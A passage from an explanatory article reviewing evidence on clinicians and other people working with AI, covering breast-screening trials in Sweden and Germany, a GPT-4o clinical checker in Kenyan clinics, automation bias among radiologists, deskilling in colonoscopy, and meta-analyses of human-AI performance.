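| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers from 44% fewer readings, with almost no extra false alarms. The evidence is less clear on interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "fewer missed cancer cases", but the difference between 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.41). The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported screening led to at most 20% more interval cancers. It met that criterion, since the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more.

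The table also shows that most of the extra cancers would not have surfaced within two years. If they would have, finding 76 more at screening should have prevented about 76 interval cancers, but the AI group had only 11 fewer. Apart from chance, there are two explanations. The AI may have led radiologists to find cancers years earlier, when they are easier to treat, or to find some that would never have caused harm. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were "in situ" (they had not spread into surrounding tissue and might never have done so). However, none of the increase was in the lowest grade of in situ cancer, which is the least likely to become dangerous. If the AI mainly brought diagnoses forward, radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group at later screenings.

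### Which part of the Swedish arrangement helped

The sorting alone explains the drop in workload, because more than nine in ten scans had one reader instead of two. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women, shows how well the score separated them.

| AI risk score | Women | Cancers found | Readers |
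|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | One |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | One |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | Two |

Radiologists probably found more cancers because of what the AI showed them, rather than how it sorted the scans. Lång and colleagues cite an estimate that two readers find 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than one, so sorting most scans to a single reader should have lowered detection slightly.

The researchers intended the score to bias the radiologists, expecting them to look harder at scans scored as high-risk and to raise fewer false alarms on those scored as low-risk. No group in the trial saw only the score or only the marks, so the trial can't show how much each contributed.

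In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, radiologists didn't see the AI's results while reading, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Replacing one of the two readers with the AI raised detection by only 4%. Showing radiologists the AI's output may therefore account for much of the larger gain in MASAI, but the two studies also used different software.

The radiologists in MASAI often overrode the AI. The researchers told them to recall women whose scores were in roughly the top 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of these women. Among the first 80,000 participants, they recalled 189 of the 490 women in this group, and 136 of the 189 had cancer. Hernström and colleagues credit these overrides with keeping false alarms low.

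In the experiment with British mammogram readers, by contrast, people missed far more cancers when the AI had missed them too. The same may have happened in Sweden. If so, either it was too rare to raise the number of interval cancers noticeably, or gains on other scans made up for it.

The score could support selective automation too. If the AI alone had decided every scan it scored from 1 to 7, this would have removed another 30,464 of the 46,345 readings in the AI group, but the six cancers radiologists found in those scans would have been missed. MASAI didn't test this. It also took place at a single centre with mostly experienced radiologists, and only programmes that already use two readers could save work as it did.

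### German radiologists who chose when to use AI

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied a larger and less controlled roll-out in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Their study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German sites. Two radiologists read every scan, and each could choose for each scan whether to use a viewer with AI.

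The viewer labelled more than half of the scans "normal" before anyone read them. It also had a "safety net", which applied to about 1.5% of scans and warned radiologists only if they had judged a scan unsuspicious and the AI had rated it highly suspicious. The safety net is an example of showing people advice only when it disagrees with them.

The adjusted detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one reader used the AI viewer, and 5.7 when neither did. The recall rate was about the same in both groups. The safety net's contribution is unusually easy to trace because the software recorded each radiologist's decision before and after the warning.

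| Safety net | Scans |
|---|---|
| Radiologist saw a warning | 2,233 |
| Radiologist changed the assessment | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 |

Warnings led to the diagnosis of 204 of the 1,679 cancers in the AI group, about one in eight. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the other radiologist reading the same scan might have caught some. They don't yet know how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings were right. At least one warning in eleven led to a cancer diagnosis, and radiologists saw a warning on fewer than one scan in a hundred, whereas the older software had marked most healthy women's scans.

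The effect of the "normal" label is harder to isolate. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on scans with the label and 67 on the others, but the labelled scans would probably be quicker to read even without it. Radiologists also found 20 cancers among the labelled scans that would have been missed if only the AI had read those scans.

The main weakness of PRAIM is that radiologists could see the "normal" labels before choosing a viewer. Some read the labelled scans in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. One practical reason was that the AI viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four images together. This switching left the AI group with more of the easy scans, much as salespeople at the Chinese education company gave their algorithm the weaker leads.

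Eisemann and colleagues had to correct for this by changing their planned analysis to account for which radiologists read each scan and whether the AI had labelled it normal.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment more than doubles the gain in detection and turns a 16% rise in recalls into a slight fall. It held up in the researchers' checks, but it can't correct for differences they didn't record. For example, a radiologist might turn to the AI viewer when tired. More than half of the adjusted gain came from in situ cancers, a larger share than in MASAI. PRAIM supports the Swedish result but would be weak evidence on its own.

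### An AI checker in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. In 2024 it gave the officers a button to request feedback from a language model on a patient's visit. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored feedback that was correct.

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) tested a replacement that ran automatically. Whenever a clinician finished part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis, GPT-4o checked it and returned a colour. Green meant no concerns. Yellow meant there was advice the clinician could choose to read. Red opened a warning that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing, but they did not have to change their decision.

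Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to the tool in early 2025. Doctors who didn't know about the tool then rated records from a sample of 5,666 visits. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI | Visits needed to avoid one error | Approximate rate without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11.3 | 28% |
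| Ordering tests | 10% | 27.8 | 36% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 | 35% |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 | 55% |

These are large gains, partly because there were so many errors to prevent. The benefit to patients is less clear. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. Most people who visit a clinic recover regardless of their care, so this measure would not easily detect a benefit. The doctors who rated the visits saw only the written records, and the tool prompted clinicians to write fuller ones, so some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may have been in the notes and not in the care. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

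Making the advice automatic was not enough to make clinicians act on it. Penda tracked the share of visits in which the AI's last check was still red for both groups, since the AI ran silently in the background for clinicians without access. In the first month, clinicians who saw the warnings left only a slightly smaller share of visits in red than those who didn't, although Penda judged most of the warnings to be sound.

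From March, Penda actively promoted the tool. Experienced colleagues coached the clinicians each week, managers discussed cases in which a warning had helped, and each clinician learned how often they left visits in red compared with their peers. The share of visits left in red then fell substantially, and the tool's effect on errors grew. The study can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of the coaching, since only clinicians with the tool received both. A hospital that installed the same software without the coaching would probably see a smaller benefit.

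The measure counts every red warning as correct, so a clinician who rightly rejects a warning looks worse than one who follows it. Clinicians could also turn a visit green by editing the record. Penda's safety reports contained no case in which the AI's advice had caused harm, but such reports may miss some harms, such as those from an unnecessary test.

### Warnings that clinicians ignore

Penda's designers spent much of their effort avoiding false alarms. In early tests, details missing from a patient's history set off red warnings too often, so the designers made the standard more lenient. In another test, acknowledging one warning triggered a new check of notes that the clinician was still writing, which produced a string of pointless warnings.

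Hospitals had learned that clinicians often override software warnings about drug allergies and dangerous drug combinations. In a 2006 review of studies, van der Sijs and colleagues found override rates between 49% and 96%.

Such rates don't show that doctors are careless. Suppose five prescriptions in 1,000 are dangerous, and the software catches all five but also flags 10% of the safe ones. It will issue about 104 warnings, 99 of them false. A doctor who overrides every warning will be right 95% of the time but will let through all five dangerous prescriptions. In 2014, Nanji and colleagues reported that doctors treating outpatients had overridden about half of their drug warnings, and that reviewers considered about half of those overrides appropriate.

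A hospital that only told its doctors to take warnings more seriously would therefore get more needless changes to safe prescriptions along with the necessary ones. It could instead raise the threshold for warnings, as Penda did, so that fewer warnings interrupt the doctor and a larger share of them are right, but some real dangers would then no longer trigger a warning.

Timing also affects whether clinicians act on a warning. Penda first considered running the check when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. When the software showed nothing on records without problems, clinicians waited in case a warning was coming, so Penda added a green tick for those records.

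### Five years of scans for blood clots

Trials rarely last long enough to show how doctors' use of AI changes over the years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examined records of 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, which 389 radiologists had read at eight US hospital sites. Between 2019 and 2022, the sites introduced AI that displayed an orange alert when it detected a clot, usually after the radiologist had opened the scan.

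Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's clot alerts in the first year and 12% by the second. When the AI found no clot, they disagreed in 2 to 3% of cases throughout.

The fall could mean that radiologists learned how accurate the AI was, or that they stopped checking it. An invented example shows why we can't tell which from the records. Both columns show what happens to 100 alerts a year.

| | Learning | Automation bias |
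|---|---|---|
| Alerts that are right | 88 | 70 |
| Rejected in the first year | 12 false alarms and 18 real clots | 30 false alarms |
| Rejected in the second year | 12 false alarms | 12 false alarms |
| Result in the second year | 18 fewer missed clots | 18 people treated for clots they don't have |

The rejection rate falls from 30% to 12% in both cases. Treatment for a clot thins the blood and can cause dangerous bleeding, so the second case would be a serious failure.

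A third possibility is that the AI raised fewer false alarms over time, because of changes in the software or in the patients, so radiologists had fewer to reject. This could explain why Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues saw no clear change in the share of scans with a diagnosed clot. The AI flagged about 11% of scans, so accepting 18 more alerts in every 100 should otherwise have raised that share by about two percentage points. However, the share varied between 7% and 14% from month to month, which could hide such a rise.

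The median radiologist's rejection rate for AI alerts fell from about 20% to zero over the five years. Among the most sceptical 5% of radiologists, the rate was at least 65% at first and at least 30% in year two, but then rose back to about 50%. Radiologists who looked at the AI's evidence least often and those who looked most often both rejected about 19% of alerts, compared with 9% for a group in between. The same rejection rate may therefore come from ignoring the alerts or from examining them closely.

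Patient deaths don't settle the question either. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe mortality as roughly unchanged, and deaths within a year were almost the same before and after the AI arrived (11.7% and 11.8%). But deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1%, which is more than chance would readily explain. These figures aren't adjusted for how ill the patients were. The share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%, and the later period included the Covid-19 pandemic. The records therefore aren't good evidence that the AI caused the extra deaths or that it was safe.

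Follow-up scans are of limited use as a check, because only 3.8% of patients had one within 30 days. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI didn't detect, 54% of the follow-up scans showed no clot according to both radiologist and AI. The first diagnosis could have been wrong, or treatment could have dissolved the clot.

To tell learning from automation bias, the hospitals would need to know which alerts were right. Specialists could reread a random sample of flagged scans from each year without seeing the AI's output or the original diagnosis. Radiologists who had learned would reject fewer correct alerts but still reject about as many false ones, whereas radiologists who had stopped checking would accept more false ones. The specialists should also reread some scans on which the AI and the radiologist both found nothing, since a clot that both missed wouldn't appear in the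 records.

Hospitals could also hide the alert on a random sample of scans until the radiologist had recorded a diagnosis. If radiologists' diagnoses came to match the hidden alerts more often as well, the likely cause would be a change in the AI, the patients or the radiologists' skill rather than deference to the alert. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to use the staggered introduction of the AI to estimate its effects on radiologists' skill and on patients' health.

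### Colonoscopy without the AI

Doctors who rely on AI may also get worse at working without it, as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators. The best-known evidence for this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can highlight possible growths on the screen during the examination. The evidence that AI helps doctors is strongest for colonoscopy and breast screening, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review.

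In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy. They looked only at colonoscopies performed without the tool, in the three months before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors were all highly experienced, so the fall was not due to beginners failing to learn.

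The study compared two periods, and other things changed between them. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Doctors using the AI also found adenomas in only 25.3% of colonoscopies, below the rate before the AI was introduced. Since trials have found that such tools increase detection, something else probably made adenomas harder to find or less common in the second period. If so, the fall of six percentage points overstates the harm from using AI.

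Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have become less attentive when no software was highlighting growths, and they might correct that more quickly than a real loss of ability. The Kenyan clinicians, by contrast, seemed to improve. The share of their visits that initially triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35% during the study, so they were avoiding mistakes before the AI pointed them out. Penda's tool explained each warning after the clinician had made a decision, whereas the colonoscopy tool pointed out growths while the doctor was still looking for them. But nobody tested whether the Kenyan clinicians' improvement would last without the tool.

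A trial could test for skill loss directly by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then having both groups work without it on similar patients.

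## What the meta-analyses find

These experiments and trials differ in their tasks, AI systems and participants, so any one of them could be an exception. A meta-analysis pools many studies to estimate an average effect and find what makes it larger or smaller. For their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues started with 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments. Each experiment had to measure how well the person performed alone, the AI alone, and the two together. Many tested several designs or measured several outcomes, which gave 370 comparisons.

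### How the effect size works

Some experiments measure the share of correct answers, others the size of errors or the quality of a text. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result into Hedges' *g*:

*g* = (average score together − average score of the yardstick) ÷ standard deviation of participants' scores

The meta-analysis also applied a small correction for experiments with few participants. The average *g* was 0.64 when people working with AI were compared with people alone (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), and −0.23 when they were compared with the person or the AI alone, whichever did better in each experiment (−0.39 to −0.07).

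Suppose people alone get 70 of 100 cases right, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If both averages held exactly, people with AI would get 76.4 right and the AI alone would get 78.7.

The same *g* can represent losses of different sizes. A *g* of −0.2 is a two-point loss if participants' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, but a 0.4-point loss if the standard deviation is two points.

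The stricter comparison also slightly understates how well the person and the AI do together, though only when they are about equally good alone. Chance then determines which one scores higher, and the researchers compare the pair with that higher score. If both are equally good and each average has a standard error of two points, the higher score will be about one point too high on average.

### A weaker person with a stronger AI

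| Comparisons | Number | *g* against the better of the two | *g* against the person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | 0.64 |
| AI stronger alone | 249 | −0.54 | 0.74 |
| Person stronger alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Deciding | 336 | −0.27 | 0.65 |
| Creating | 34 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| AI explained its output | 142 | −0.25 | 0.62 |
| AI gave no explanation | 228 | −0.21 | 0.65 |
| AI showed its confidence | 101 | −0.12 | 0.59 |
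| AI did not show its confidence | 269 | −0.29 | 0.66 |

(Where the person is stronger, both columns use the same yardstick. The figures differ only because they come from separate statistical models, and an analysis of those comparisons alone puts both at 0.39.)

How well people do with AI help depends mostly on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When the AI was better, its help closed a little over half of the gap between people's own scores and the AI's. When the person was better, the two together usually did better than either alone.

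The average therefore depends on which tasks researchers chose. The AI was stronger in two thirds of the comparisons. If it had been stronger in only 46% of them, a simple weighted average of −0.54 and 0.46 would have been zero.

Both patterns appeared in one set of experiments, which varied the task but kept the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy the same.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
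|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Participants could have scored 69% on the reviews without any ability to tell when the AI was wrong. Never following the AI would have given 55% and always following it 73%, so following it in a random 78% of disagreements would have given 55 + 0.78 × 18 = 69%. Participants lost four points by sometimes keeping their own answer when the AI disagreed.

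The AI was less accurate than people on the birds, so following it at random could only have lowered their scores. To reach 90%, they had to know when to trust it. If their errors were unrelated to the AI's, they picked the right answer in about 86% of the cases where either their own answer or the AI's was right, but not both.

Malone explains the pattern in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* by saying that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. But the pattern could appear even if they weren't. Suppose that, on both tasks, a person switches to the AI's answer in 60% of the cases where only the AI is right and 30% of the cases where only the person is right. If their errors are unrelated to the AI's, this person scores about 70% on the reviews, below the AI alone, and 83% on the birds, above either alone.

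### Deciding and creating

In decision tasks, participants chose between options or gave a number. In creation tasks, they produced something open-ended, such as a text summary. The gain of 0.19 in creation tasks could be due to chance, since it comes from only 34 comparisons, but it differs significantly from the loss in decision tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines insight, which people supply, with routine filling-in, which AI can do at least as well as people.

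The advantage of creation tasks may partly be another case of the person being stronger than the AI. In these tasks, people with AI beat the AI alone by 1.07 standard deviations and people alone by 0.52, so people alone were ahead of the AI alone by about half a standard deviation. AI has become much better at writing since 2023, so the advantage of creation tasks may have shrunk.

### Explanations, confidence and feedback

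Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average, and neither did using experts as participants. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers might give these features less attention and instead study how to divide the work between people and AI.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, dispute this. They re-examined the same 74 papers and found only ten in which some participants were told the right answer as they went along. The typical experiment had one session, no practice and about 30 cases. Without feedback, people have little chance to learn when an explanation signals a mistake.

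In experiments with explanations but no feedback, the human-AI pair did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, by 0.31 (95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, the pair did better by 0.30, but this estimate is based on 24 comparisons and the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. No experiment in the set gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so differences between the tasks could explain the gap. The direction stayed the same when Berger and colleagues adjusted, one at a time, for the features considered in the original meta-analysis.

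Hullman and colleagues argue that some experiments give participants too little information for even an ideal decision-maker to find the right answer. For example, nobody can give advice the right weight without knowing how often it is correct. A low score in such an experiment isn't evidence of poor judgement.

Feedback doesn't always solve the problem, however. The fact-checkers who worked with GPT-4o saw the right answer after every statement and were still overconfident. Experiments without feedback may also be more realistic for the many jobs that provide little of it.

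### How far the average can be trusted

The average effect does not reliably predict how any particular arrangement will perform. About 98% of the variation between results reflects real differences between the comparisons rather than chance differences in who took part. The true effects have a standard deviation of about 1.1, so neither a loss of 1.3 nor a gain of 0.9 would be unusual. In decision tasks scored by accuracy, the person and the AI together did better than either alone in 140 of 315 comparisons (44%).

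The experiments also mostly tested two arrangements. Berger and colleagues counted 236 comparisons that used automatic display and 114 that used answer-first, but only eight that let people request advice. In two, the AI's solution took effect unless the person vetoed it.

Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the work. In one, physical therapists gave the AI feedback on features of each patient's case, and the AI then made the assessment. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 87% for the AI without that feedback and 75% for the therapists. In another, an AI classified the images on which its expected accuracy was higher than a person's and passed the rest to people. Together they scored 84%, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 67% for people alone. In the third, people edited summaries that an AI had drafted. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7,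 compared with 5.8 for summaries people wrote alone.

These three had an average gain of 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87. That is too uncertain to show that dividing the work is better, but the fact-checking test of selective automation also suggests that it is. The overall average of −0.23 probably understates what a well-chosen division can achieve.

All 370 comparisons came from laboratory or online settings, which could bias the average in either direction. Professionals who have information the AI lacks should do better than participants who have only the same information as the AI. But none of the participants had a second task at the same time, and in the flight simulators, other tasks made people miss the automation's failures.

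The AI systems were old, and results seemed to improve over the period. Human-AI pairs did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.56 in papers from 2020 and by 0.47 in those from 2021, then performed about equally in 2022 (0.01) and slightly better in 2023 (0.11). *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people can oversee AI, notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect for 2022 and 2023.

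The gain over people alone was about the same in 2020 and 2022, so these results don't show that people had learned to work with AI. By subtraction, the AI's lead over people fell from about 0.85 in the 2020 papers to roughly zero in 2022 and 2023. Researchers seem to have moved to tasks where the AI was less dominant. As AI overtakes people on more tasks, people working with AI should on average fall further behind the better of the two working alone, even if the help they get from AI grows.

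Selective publication is less of a concern for the negative result, since journals would probably favour positive ones. But small experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which suggests that the true gain is below 0.64.

### Generative AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators. AI agents searched for papers, judged which ones qualified and extracted the numbers. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers and 1,955 comparisons, almost none of them from the earlier set.

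| | 2024 meta-analysis | *AutoAnalysis* |
|---|---|---|
| Against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Comparisons that included the AI alone | 370 of 370 | 171 of 1,955 |

The overall finding is the same. The difference between −0.23 and −0.35 could easily be due to chance, and leaving out eight unusual experiments changes the new figure to −0.20. More than nine in ten of the new comparisons used only the easier standard of comparison.

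Two findings did change. Dividing the work was now associated with better results on both measures, and explanations with larger gains over people alone. The researchers treat both findings as ideas to test in new experiments, because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. The gains with explanations may have come from people following a stronger AI more often, so they don't show that people got better at spotting errors.

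The automated method could have introduced errors. A second AI model from another company rechecked samples of 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers, and found no wrong numbers among the extracted results. The researchers' own checks also used samples this small.

### Clinicians

An older medical review, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), looked only at the harm from bad advice. It searched for studies of automation bias in several fields and found 74 that qualified. It pooled four of these, which compared clinicians who received wrong computer output with clinicians who didn't (Goddard's doctoral thesis explains the method). The risk of a wrong decision was 26% higher with the wrong output (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%).

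Clinicians made the error in 231 of 427 cases with the wrong output (54%) and in 172 of 407 without it (42%). The difference is 12 percentage points, so wrong advice did not mislead them in 26% of cases. The wrong output spoiled about one in five of the decisions they would otherwise have got right. On the puzzles with planted chatbot errors, the share was about three in ten.

Three of the four studies concerned computer readings of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. The fourth compared nurses checking computer-generated drug orders with nurses checking handwritten ones, so it didn't test advice in the usual sense. Leaving that study out hardly changes the result.

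In four other studies, clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6 to 11% of cases after using a computer system. In one of these studies, this happened in 7% of cases, but the overall share of correct answers still rose from 29% to 50%.

There is still little pooled evidence on clinicians working with language models. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten peer-reviewed studies up to June 2025, but could combine only two or three for any one outcome. They estimated a 59% improvement in diagnostic accuracy, but the confidence interval runs from a 92% fall to a 33-fold rise, which is too wide to show whether accuracy improves or worsens.

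Wang and colleagues found that clinicians scored 4.9 points higher on diagnosis and treatment decisions with a language model (0.7 to 9.1), but they predict that the effect in a new setting could range from 32 points lower to 41 points higher. Clinicians saved no time on average. The models improved the quality of medical documents, but factual errors remained common, at about 26 to 36%. In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians using it did not always outperform it.
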